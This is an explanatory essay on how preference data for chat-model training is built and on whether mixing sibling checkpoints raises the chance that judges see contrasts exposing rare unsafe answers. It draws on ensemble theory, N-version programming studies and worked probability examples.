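# Does sampling from sibling checkpoints expose rare misbehavior or hide it?

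## How preference data is made and why developers mix checkpoints

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, can continue any passage but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations. Most developers follow this with preference training. To make the preference data for this stage, they show a judge two or more answers to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. The judge may be a paid annotator, a language model, or a scoring model trained on earlier judgments. Nobody has written a formula for a good answer, but telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, gives this as a core reason the approach works.

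Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, so by this stage they usually have several versions of the same model. Some sample answers for the judge from more than one checkpoint, hoping for variety. Variety matters particularly for safety, because the judge can mark down an unsafe answer only if one is sampled.

### One prompt from sampling to training

A parent might type, "My two-year-old has a fever. How much ibuprofen can I give her?" A language model writes its reply by giving each possible next word a probability, picking one by a weighted draw, and repeating, so two runs on the same prompt usually produce different texts. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on unlikely words. In this example, one run produces a dose based on body weight and a reminder to check the label, while the other produces an adult dose. The judge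 picks the first of these two candidates, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

Many thousands of such records can train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, higher for answers that judges would like better. Training it requires a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

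$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that either one is chosen. If one leads by two points, its predicted chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and subtracting ten points from both leaves the prediction unchanged. So if both candidates recommend an adult dose, the penalty for that error cancels, and the judge's choice depends on something else, such as tone or length.

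A set of candidates gives *exposure* to a misbehavior if at least one of them shows it. A pair gives a *visible contrast* if exactly one candidate shows it, and is a *shared failure* if both do. Shared failures still carry some information. Lambert points out that a chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and that models can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. If one candidate overdoses the child slightly and the other severely, a careful judge will prefer the smaller overdose. But such a comparison gives no evidence that a correct dose is better than both.

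Once the developer has a reward model, it can run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually also penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point. The process is still called RLHF even when the judge is a machine.

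Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without a reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but scores an answer by how much more likely the policy makes it than a frozen copy of the starting model does. Training then widens the gap in score between chosen and rejected answers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers describe a small case of cancellation during DPO. Certain formatting markers appeared in both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the training objective pushed their probability up and down at once. They suspected that this caused repetitive endings and abrupt stops, and they removed the markers from the calculation.

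### A ladder of relatedness

Two candidates can come from sources that share everything or almost nothing. The table below lists these relationships from closest to most distant. A pretraining seed, which appears in the fourth row, is the number that determines a model's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data.

| Relation between the two sources | What they share | What can make their answers differ |
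|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one checkpoint | All weights | The random draw, the temperature, any added instructions |
| Snapshots of one run | All training up to the earlier snapshot | The training steps in between |
| Separate fine-tunes of one base | Pretrained weights | Fine-tuning data, method and chance |
| Same recipe, new pretraining seed | Data and method, but no weights | Starting weights and data order |
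| Different developers | No weights; often much web text, sometimes a teacher model | Nearly everything else |

Sibling checkpoints are snapshots of one training run or separate fine-tunes of one base model. Models trained from different random seeds or by different developers are independently trained, but only in the sense that their weights are independent.

The ladder sorts models by ancestry, not by behavior. Snapshots from before and after safety training may well behave more differently than two companies' finished assistants. Some real models also fall between rungs. For Llama 3, Meta branched off the main pretraining run and continued the branch on a trillion tokens (word pieces) of mostly code. The resulting "code expert" is a sibling that shares only part of its pretraining with the main model. A small and a large model from one family share no weights but much of a recipe, so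 they belong near the reseeded models.

### Anthropic's mixed snapshots

Anthropic published an early and influential account of mixing checkpoints in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, from the same model or from two different ones, and picked one.

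The team noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and thought this was because the data had too few very good answers. So they trained the best policy they could, collected fresh comparisons on its answers, and trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged data. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

The remedy raised a new concern for Bai and colleagues, who wrote that "RLHF tends to decrease the policy's entropy". Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, so a low-entropy policy gives much the same answer each time. As entropy fell, comparisons between the policy's samples would cover a narrower range of answers. They "partially" addressed this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different points in RL training and from different weekly rounds. Each round trained a new policy rather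 than continuing the old one, so on the ladder this mixes snapshots of one run with separate fine-tunes of one base, all of them siblings. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the arrangement let them track progress by comparing models and would "(perhaps) improve data diversity".

That "perhaps" fits what they measured. They scored the data with their final reward model, and the later rounds supplied many more high-scoring answers. The model's accuracy at predicting the human favorite was 74% on the earliest data, 70% on data from a stage that filtered many samples down to the best, and 67% on the newest, which suggests that the comparisons were getting harder. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

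None of these results isolates the effect of mixing snapshots. The newest data came from more policies and better ones, so the controlled experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quality. Separating them would require collecting the same number of comparisons from the latest snapshot alone.

The gap is wider for safety, because the weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons about helpfulness and none from red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful replies). The 44,000 red-team comparisons came from the two earlier stages, before the team had several RLHF snapshots to mix. So the case that made the practice known did not test it on unsafe behavior.

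### How developers have filled the pool since

Meta adopted a similar arrangement. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from "two different model variants", sampled at varying temperatures, "in order to maximize the diversity". Over six rounds of training, the Llama 3 team deployed multiple models and drew each pair of answers from two of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that these models could have different data mixes and training recipes, to get different strengths and "increased data diversity". The team then discarded pairs whose answers were too similar. Both descriptions give diversity as an aim but report no measurement of it.

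*Llama 2* does, however, report how its safety pairs turned out, which few papers do. Annotators labeled each answer safe or unsafe. In 18% of the pairs the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. So in about two thirds of the pairs with any unsafe answer, both answers were unsafe, even though the protocol used two model variants to increase diversity. Annotators were writing prompts meant to break the model, so the rates reveal little about ordinary use. Meta also left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the figures undercount pairs with one answer of each kind by an unknown amount. "Unsafe" is a broad label, and two unsafe answers may go wrong in different ways. Without a matching set of pairs from a single variant, nobody can tell whether using two helped.

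Developers use sibling checkpoints rather than unrelated models, which would surely differ more, because they want on-policy data, meaning candidates from the policy itself or a very recent version of it. Meta gathered new comparisons on its latest versions before each round because a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the policy starts writing answers unlike those the reward model trained on. Lambert describes looser usage in the field, where "on-policy" often means data from the current family of models. Siblings seem close enough to the policy to be relevant and different enough from it to add variety.

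Developers without large annotation budgets often gathered answers from many unrelated models instead. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 17 models "to avoid the sameness of comparison responses", drew four at random for each of some 64,000 prompts, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score the results. They included strong and weak models from the same series so that a recognizable style would not become a stand-in for quality. The pool was less varied than its size suggests, because ten of the 17 models belonged to the LLaMA series and a random draw of four would include at least two of those about 84% of the time. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, updated this pool and added pairs that compared an answer from the fine-tuned model the policy started from with one from an outside model.

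Recent pipelines differ widely in how many checkpoints they sample from, and some use only one. The Korean company Upstage, in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), typically sampled 8 to 16 answers per prompt from the current policy for reinforcement learning. It then ran rounds of DPO on data that included safety scenarios in 38 risk categories.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 65 models for every prompt. Judging all 2,080 possible pairs would have been too much work, so it sorted the answers into five clusters by similarity and kept the most central answer from each, except that it always kept GPT-4's answer for the cluster containing it. This makes the candidates more varied, but it could easily lose a rare unsafe answer, because a more typical answer will be kept instead unless the unsafe one forms its own cluster. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider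 and colleagues, 2026) used 30 models from 12 families and a reward model to choose which two answers the judge would compare. Its new methods favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. They matched or beat earlier approaches with as little as a sixth of the data, on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. Such methods will favor pairs that include a misbehavior only if the reward model already scores that misbehavior low.

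Developers can also label pairs without a judge. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on the quality of answer pairs, sorts common datasets partly by whether both answers come from the same source. In one of its types, the stronger model's answer is always labeled the winner. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses this method, with a small model's answers as chosen and an even smaller model's as rejected. Melikidze and colleagues say the method helped train two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. The assumption that the stronger model's answer is better seems to hold well enough for general quality. It can backfire for a particular misbehavior, because the pair rewards the misbehavior whenever only the stronger model misbehaves.

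Mixed sources reliably produce differences in competence. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, ranked five candidates per prompt from models of different sizes, and the smallest model came last on about 80% of prompts. A judge would easily have seen that contrast, but it was mostly between a weak model and stronger ones and may have nothing to do with safety.

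### Two kinds of rarity

Whether a wider pool helps with unsafe behavior depends on why that behavior is rare. In the ibuprofen example, suppose the policy answers the parent's prompt correctly 499 times out of 500 and gives an adult dose once. This misbehavior is rare across samples, meaning that any given answer could show it but is unlikely to. When one does, the other candidate will almost certainly be sound, so the contrast will nearly always be visible. Drawing more samples from the same checkpoint will eventually turn up the mistake, and adding a sibling speeds up the search only if the sibling makes the mistake more often.

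Suppose the policy handles dosage questions well in general, but a parent in Quebec writes in French and gives the child's weight in pounds. The policy reads the number as kilograms nearly every time, so the dose it recommends is more than double the correct one. This misbehavior is rare across prompts, but when a prompt triggers it, two samples from the policy will almost always both be wrong. Drawing 16 candidates instead of two mostly gives the judge more overdoses to compare. The judge needs a candidate from a source that doesn't make this error, and a sibling may have inherited it from the shared base. Even a wide pool of models won't help if nobody puts the French prompt into the dataset.

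A comparison provides information about a misbehavior only when the candidates differ on it. Including sibling checkpoints in the pool is therefore useful for safety if their responses differ in misbehavior, and not just in wording, length or skill, on the prompts where the policy fails.

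## What ensemble theory says about diversity and shared failure

Two older fields have studied when errors coincide. Statisticians study ensembles, groups of models whose predictions are averaged or put to a vote, and have worked out how much disagreement among the models helps. Software engineers asked whether programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs, which is closer to the question about checkpoints.

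### Error and spread in an average

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The average of the two predictions is 10.5, and its squared error is only 0.25. Each prediction lies 2.5 from that average, so the spread (the mean squared distance from the average) is 6.25, and 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that this always works. For M predictions f₁ to f_M with average f̄, and a true value y,

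$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

To prove it, we write each model's error as its distance from the average plus the error of the average, then square and take the mean. The cross term vanishes because the distances from the average sum to zero. The result is called the ambiguity decomposition because Krogh and Vedelsby called the spread "ambiguity".

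The spread does not involve y, so anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer. The average error is always at least as large as the spread, which makes the spread useful for finding hard cases. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to imitate a square wave, each time adding whichever of 800 random examples the networks disagreed on most. The ensemble learned better than one given random examples. A developer could likewise look for difficult prompts by finding those on which its checkpoints disagree. But Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that low spread does not imply low error. If both models had predicted 13, the spread would be zero and the squared error 9.

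The decomposition describes models that already exist. In 1996 Ueda and Nakano asked what to expect before training, when the data and starting weights could still turn out differently. With a noise-free target, the expected squared error of the average is

$$\overline{\text{bias}}^{\,2} + \frac{1}{M}\,\overline{\text{variance}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\overline{\text{covariance}}$$

Bias is the gap between a model's typical prediction and the truth, variance is how much its prediction changes from one training run to the next, and covariance is how much two members' predictions vary together. The bars denote averages over members or pairs of members. Adding members shrinks the variance term but not the covariance. An ensemble of ten unbiased models, each with a variance of 4, has an expected error of 0.4 if the covariance between members is zero and 3.1 if the covariance is 3.

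Averaging over more siblings won't remove an error they all inherit from their base model. The error counts as bias if the base is taken as given, and as covariance if the base is treated as one of many that pretraining could have produced.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended this decomposition beyond squared error. They proved that, for a broad class of error measures, expected loss equals average bias plus average variance minus diversity, provided that the rule for combining predictions matches the measure. They warn against maximizing diversity, because it lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed. When they trained networks with 20 or 100 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, the smaller networks were more diverse but formed a worse ensemble because each was less accurate.

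### Disagreement that a vote wastes

These formulas do not apply directly to preference data, because the answers in it are not averaged. Majority voting is closer, since each vote is either right or wrong. For voting, Wood and colleagues proved that no measure of disagreement alone can determine how much diversity helps, because the effect depends on what the right answer is.

Brown and Kuncheva distinguish between "good" and "bad" diversity. If two of three voters are right, the majority is right despite the dissent, which is good diversity. If only one is right, the majority is wrong and the correct vote is wasted, which is bad diversity. A simple count of disagreements cannot tell these cases apart, because two of the three pairs of voters disagree in both.

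The distinction matters much less for preference data. A judge who sees a random pair from either trio has a two-in-three chance of seeing a contrast, and the judge needs the lone correct answer that the vote would discard. Suppose instead that each candidate answer to a prompt independently has a 60% chance of being unsafe. With five candidates, a majority will be unsafe 68% of the time, so voting is worse than using one answer. But the chance that the set contains both a safe and an unsafe answer rises from 48% with two candidates to 91% with five.

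So a mixture that makes a poor ensemble can make a good preference set. The important factor for the judge is how often failures coincide, and the software engineers' theory is more useful for studying that.

### Why separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The idea dates from the 1970s and has mostly been used in safety-critical systems, because writing a program several times is expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Its appeal depends on the versions failing independently. In that case, if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million.

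Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate teams would not achieve this. Imagine all the programs that teams might write to a specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x. Pick two programs at random. On that particular input, the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that users supply gives

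$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The last step uses the definition of variance. The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

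That excess is small, but when failures are rare it can make up most of the rate at which two programs fail together. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Two programs from this population fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

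The same population would work well for a judge comparing two outputs. Although the failures are far from independent, when one program fails, the other also fails only about 3% of the time, so nearly every failure would produce a visible difference between the outputs.

The same notation describes the two kinds of rarity. Let θ(x) now be the chance that an answer from one checkpoint to prompt x shows some misbehavior. If θ(x) is 1 in 500 on every prompt, its variance is zero, and two samples both misbehave about four times in a million. If instead one prompt in 500 triggers the misbehavior every time, the average rate is still 0.2%, but every failure is shared. A developer therefore can't tell from the average rate alone whether a second sample will behave differently when the first misbehaves.

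Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. With a separate θ for methods A and B, the result becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the second coin lands tails 60% of the time where the first lands tails 40% of the time, and vice versa, both land tails only 24% of the time. So two methods with opposite weaknesses can, at least in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

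### A shared ancestor as a shared influence

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, thought that covariances would probably not be negative in practice. Their own subject was what happens when separately written programs go through the same debugging. Let ξ(x,t) be the chance that a random program still fails on input x after its faults have been fixed using test set t, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ over the test sets that might have been chosen. If both programs use the same randomly chosen test set, then

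$$P(\text{both fail on } x) = \zeta(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\xi(x,t)\big)$$

The variance appears because a test set that misses a fault in one program tends to miss it in the other. Popov and Littlewood suggest that similar mathematics could describe other shared influences, such as a mistaken instruction sent to every team.

A shared base model seems to fit the same pattern, with the base in place of the test set. Suppose half of the base models a recipe might produce misread pounds as kilograms in the French dosage prompt, and every fine-tune keeps its base's behavior. If two models have separately pretrained bases, both will fail 25% of the time, and only one will fail 50% of the time, which provides a contrast. Two siblings will both fail 50% of the time and never provide a contrast. This is the extreme case, since fine-tuning can change the behavior, and how often it does is an empirical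 question.

Popov and Littlewood also analyzed back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. In the worst case, programs that fail together always give the same wrong output, so the comparison never reveals those failures. Engineers fix the other failures until only the shared ones remain. Each program gets better, but the pair fails together as often as before.

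Repeated rounds of preference training carry a similar risk, because they remove the misbehavior that candidates disagree on and may leave the rest. The analogy is imperfect because a human judge can recognize that two matching answers are both unsafe, and a developer can record this with a separate label, as Meta did for *Llama 2*.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their failure distributions because hardly any data existed. Knight and Leveson published some in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more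 inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 127 or so such inputs that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of about 100, well above the 2.33 needed at their chosen confidence level.

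About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and all the common faults analyzed appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. The students made the same mistakes without copying each other because parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, which is what variation in θ(x) means.

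Supporters of N-version programming objected, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the students had worked on a small problem with a casual process and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA study in which there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

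In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for coincident failures. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had tested for them, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence.

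Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. A different process might well produce fewer shared failures, but that would need its own test. They also limited their claim to this particular program and said that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. It did help considerably, reducing the average failure rate from 700 in a million for single programs to 40 in a million for majority votes of three, although independence would have implied about one in a million. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

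Evidence from industry has not settled how much diversity helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of catastrophic failures caused by software design faults in the aircraft and railway systems that used design diversity. They also found too little published data to tell whether other methods would have worked as well for the same effort.

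### Two error rates and a correlation

For two particular models, the arithmetic needs only three numbers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to study cases in which two models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement (FA). If the models err at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

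Here σ₁ is √(p₁(1 − p₁)), the standard deviation of the first model's errors when a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, and σ₂ is the same quantity for the second model. The same formula gives the rate of shared failure when the errors are unsafe answers. Whatever the correlation, this rate must lie within limits known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; FA \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

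If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they both fail on 0.5% of inputs when their errors are independent. Shared failure can reach 5% if the second model errs only on inputs where the first also errs.

Adding the two error rates counts each shared failure twice, so exposure is p₁ + p₂ − FA. Visible contrast excludes shared failures, so it is p₁ + p₂ − 2FA. The table assumes two sources, one of them the policy, that each misbehave 10% of the time. Its middle values of ρ come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. They measured acceptance of false claims, not unsafe answers.

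| Correlation ρ | Shared failure | Exposure | Visible contrast | Share of the policy's failures paired with a sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

With equal error rates p, the last column is (1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is almost exactly 1 − ρ for rare misbehavior. At a correlation of 0.36, the other model also fails in about 36% of the cases where the policy fails, however rare those failures are.

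When error rates are unequal, visible contrast and the share in the last column can move in opposite directions. If the partner misbehaves 20% of the time instead of 10%, and ρ stays at 0.36, visible contrast rises from 11.5% to 17.4%, but the share of the policy's own failures that come with a sound answer drops from 58% to 37%. The extra contrasts mostly show the partner misbehaving while the policy behaves well. They may still help train a reward model, but they don't correct what the policy currently gets wrong.

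The correlation can also be modest when one program's failures are all shared by the other. Two of Knight and Leveson's programs overlooked the same way in which three points can lie on a straight line. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program failed too. This is the most overlap the two failure rates allow (the Fréchet upper bound), yet the correlation is only about 0.4 because the rates are so different. If the program with 37 failures were the policy, its partner would be wrong on every input where the policy failed. With the roles reversed, the partner would be correct on 194 of the policy's 231 failures. Eckhardt and Lee were also skeptical of describing coincident errors by a single correlation, because the chance of failing together probably varies with the input.

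### What to measure in siblings and independent models

Littlewood and colleagues distinguish diversity in how teams build programs, in the programs themselves, and in when the programs fail. Only the last protects a system, and the first two are ways of trying to achieve it. Mixing checkpoints from different rounds guarantees differences in training, but not in when the models misbehave.

Let θ_P(x) be the chance that the policy misbehaves on prompt x, and θ_S(x) the chance that another source does. The two models draw their answers separately, so the rate at which the policy misbehaves and the other source does not is

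$$E[\theta_P(1-\theta_S)] = E[\theta_P] - E[\theta_P]\,E[\theta_S] - \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_P, \theta_S)$$

The natural baseline is a second sample from the policy itself, for which the covariance becomes Var(θ_P). A sibling beats this baseline when E[θ_Pθ_S] is smaller than E[θ_P²]. This happens if the sibling misbehaves less often than the policy on the prompts where the policy tends to fail, regardless of how it behaves on other prompts.

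The same test applies to an independently trained model. It shares no weights with the policy, which removes one reason for their failures to coincide, but it may have been trained on much of the same web text and will face the same difficult prompts. Knight and Leveson's programmers also shared no code, yet their programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An independent model could even be a worse choice than a sibling checkpoint if it has had no safety training and fails wherever the policy does.

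A developer could estimate all of this with a fairly simple experiment. For each prompt, it would sample two answers from the policy, one from a sibling, and one from an independently trained model, then label each answer safe or unsafe. The fraction of prompts on which both policy answers are unsafe estimates E[θ_P²]. The fraction on which the first policy answer and the sibling's are both unsafe estimates E[θ_Pθ_S], and likewise for the independent model. Rare misbehavior requires many prompts, since at a rate of 1 in 500, 10,000 prompts yield about 20 failures in each of the four sets of answers. The results would also depend on the prompts, because red-team prompts and ordinary ones give different averages and variances.

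This experiment would show which source is better to pair with one policy, but not how much of the overlap in failures comes from shared pretraining. To measure that, researchers would need several base models pretrained from different seeds and several fine-tunes of each, with the data and method held fixed. They could then compare how often failures coincide between fine-tunes of the same base and between fine-tunes of different bases.

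## A worked model of when mixing checkpoints helps

It is easier to see what a second checkpoint contributes by looking at a single prompt than at covariances, which summarize many prompts at once. Suppose checkpoint A misbehaves on a prompt with probability a, checkpoint B does so with probability b, and every answer is drawn independently. Most of the rates in the examples below are hypothetical.

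### Exposure in a mixed set

If a developer draws n_A answers from A and n_B from B, all of them are sound with probability (1 − a)^n_A × (1 − b)^n_B. Exposure is the remaining probability. For any number of checkpoints with rates p_k,

$$P(\text{exposure}) = 1 - \prod_k (1-p_k)^{n_k}$$

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for the chance that at least one of several answers to a math problem is right. They saved eight checkpoints while training a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. On problems from AIME 2024, a math competition, the chance of at least one right answer in 64 was more than 19 percentage points higher when the answers were spread over the eight checkpoints than when they all came from the last one. So checkpoints from one run can differ a lot on particular prompts, at least in what they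 get right.

Software testers use the formula too. They divide a program's possible inputs into groups and ask whether to test every group or pick inputs at random. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review a proof that, when the groups are of equal size, testing the same number of inputs from each is at least as likely to find a failure as picking inputs at random. For checkpoints, this means an even split never gives less exposure than picking a checkpoint at random for each answer. The advantage may be small, since a refined version of the method beat random testing by about 7.5% on average in programs with planted errors. The guarantee is also only relative to random choice, because drawing every answer from the checkpoint that misbehaves most always gives the highest exposure.

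### Contrast in a pair

Two answers from A differ if the first misbehaves and the second doesn't, or the reverse, which has probability 2a(1 − a). With one answer from each checkpoint, the probability is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), or a + b − 2ab. Suppose the developer instead took half of its pairs entirely from A and half entirely from B. The average contrast would be a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), and the advantage of mixing is

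$$(a + b - 2ab) - (a - a^2 + b - b^2) = (a-b)^2$$

Because a square can't be negative, mixing within pairs is never worse than this average. The gain depends only on the gap between the two rates on that prompt. A gap of one percentage point adds 0.01 points of contrast, and a gap of 75 points adds 56. Half of the gain comes from higher exposure and half from fewer shared failures.

In a larger set, a contrast is available unless all the answers misbehave or none do:

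$$P(\text{contrast}) = 1 - \prod_k (1-p_k)^{n_k} - \prod_k p_k^{n_k}$$

For answers from a single model, this reduces to a formula in *Where Groups Split* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning methods that compare each answer with the average of its group. If every answer gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, when k of G answers are right, the update for that prompt scales with √(k(G − k))/G. For eight answers, this factor is zero if all are right or all are wrong, 0.33 if one differs from the rest, and 0.5 if they split evenly.

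*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a simple demonstration with DPO. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. It wrote 81 after training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, but only 6.1 after training on pairs in which both answers had three.

### A flaw that is rare across samples

Suppose checkpoint A never misbehaves on the prompt and checkpoint B misbehaves once in 100 answers. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* reports rates close to these for one harmful request to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and after a late stage of training. A measured rate of zero means only that the behavior was too rare to turn up. By a formula from Chen and colleagues, 50,000 draws without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 17,000.

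The table shows exposure for sets of three sizes.

| Source of the answers | 4 answers | 16 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from B | 3.94% | 14.9% | 86.6% |
| Half from A, half from B | 1.99% | 7.7% | 63.4% |
| All from A or all from B, by coin toss | 1.97% | 7.4% | 43.3% |

With four answers, the even split exposes misbehavior 0.02 percentage points more often than the coin toss, or on two more prompts in 10,000. Both methods produce the same average number of misbehaving answers, and when that average is far below one, it nearly equals the chance of seeing at least one. Exposure therefore depends almost entirely on the number of draws and the average misbehavior rate.

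At 200 answers, mixing helps because it guards against sampling only the wrong checkpoint. Half the time, the coin picks the checkpoint without the flaw, and no number of draws from it will reveal the flaw. But a developer who already suspects B would do better to draw all 200 from B.

Many flaws are much rarer than 1 in 100. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million answers to each of 20 everyday prompts from a 0.8-billion-parameter model and searched them for seven behaviors, such as profanity or stray Chinese characters. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behavior, 108 turned up at least 500 times, at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10. At the lowest of these rates, finding one example takes about 100,000 draws on average.

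For comparison, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the *Tulu 3* preference dataset has 271,000 prompts. If a flaw appeared in 1 in 100,000 answers to every prompt, a dataset of that size with two answers per prompt would contain about five examples of it, nearly all of them visible contrasts with an unflawed answer.

### A flaw that is rare across prompts

In the earlier French prompt, a parent gives a child's weight in pounds. Suppose policy A reads the number as kilograms 95% of the time, while sibling B, fine-tuned on different data, does so 20% of the time.

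| Pair | Exposure | Shared failure | Visible contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from A | 99.75% | 90.25% | 9.5% |
| Two answers from B | 36% | 4% | 32% |
| One from each | 96% | 19% | 77% |

Two answers from A almost always include at least one overdose, but in nine out of ten pairs both answers contain one. Replacing one of A's answers with an answer from B slightly lowers the chance of seeing an overdose, but makes it eight times as likely that only one answer contains one. In nearly all of these contrasting pairs, the overdose is in A's answer, so training on the comparison corrects the model.

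Drawing more answers from A is a slow substitute for mixing checkpoints. Four draws include both a correct dose and an overdose 18.5% of the time, and 16 draws do so 56% of the time. Matching the mixed pair takes 29 draws. The developer must then find a correct dose among the overdoses and show it to the judge, because two answers picked at random from the 29 still differ only 9.5% of the time.

### A flaw that both siblings inherited

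If B inherited this error from the shared base model, it may also misread the weight 95% of the time. Then a − b is zero, and every kind of pair gives a contrast of 9.5%. More siblings with the same flaw don't help either. If ten of them give one answer each, at least one dose is correct 40% of the time, the same as with ten answers from A.

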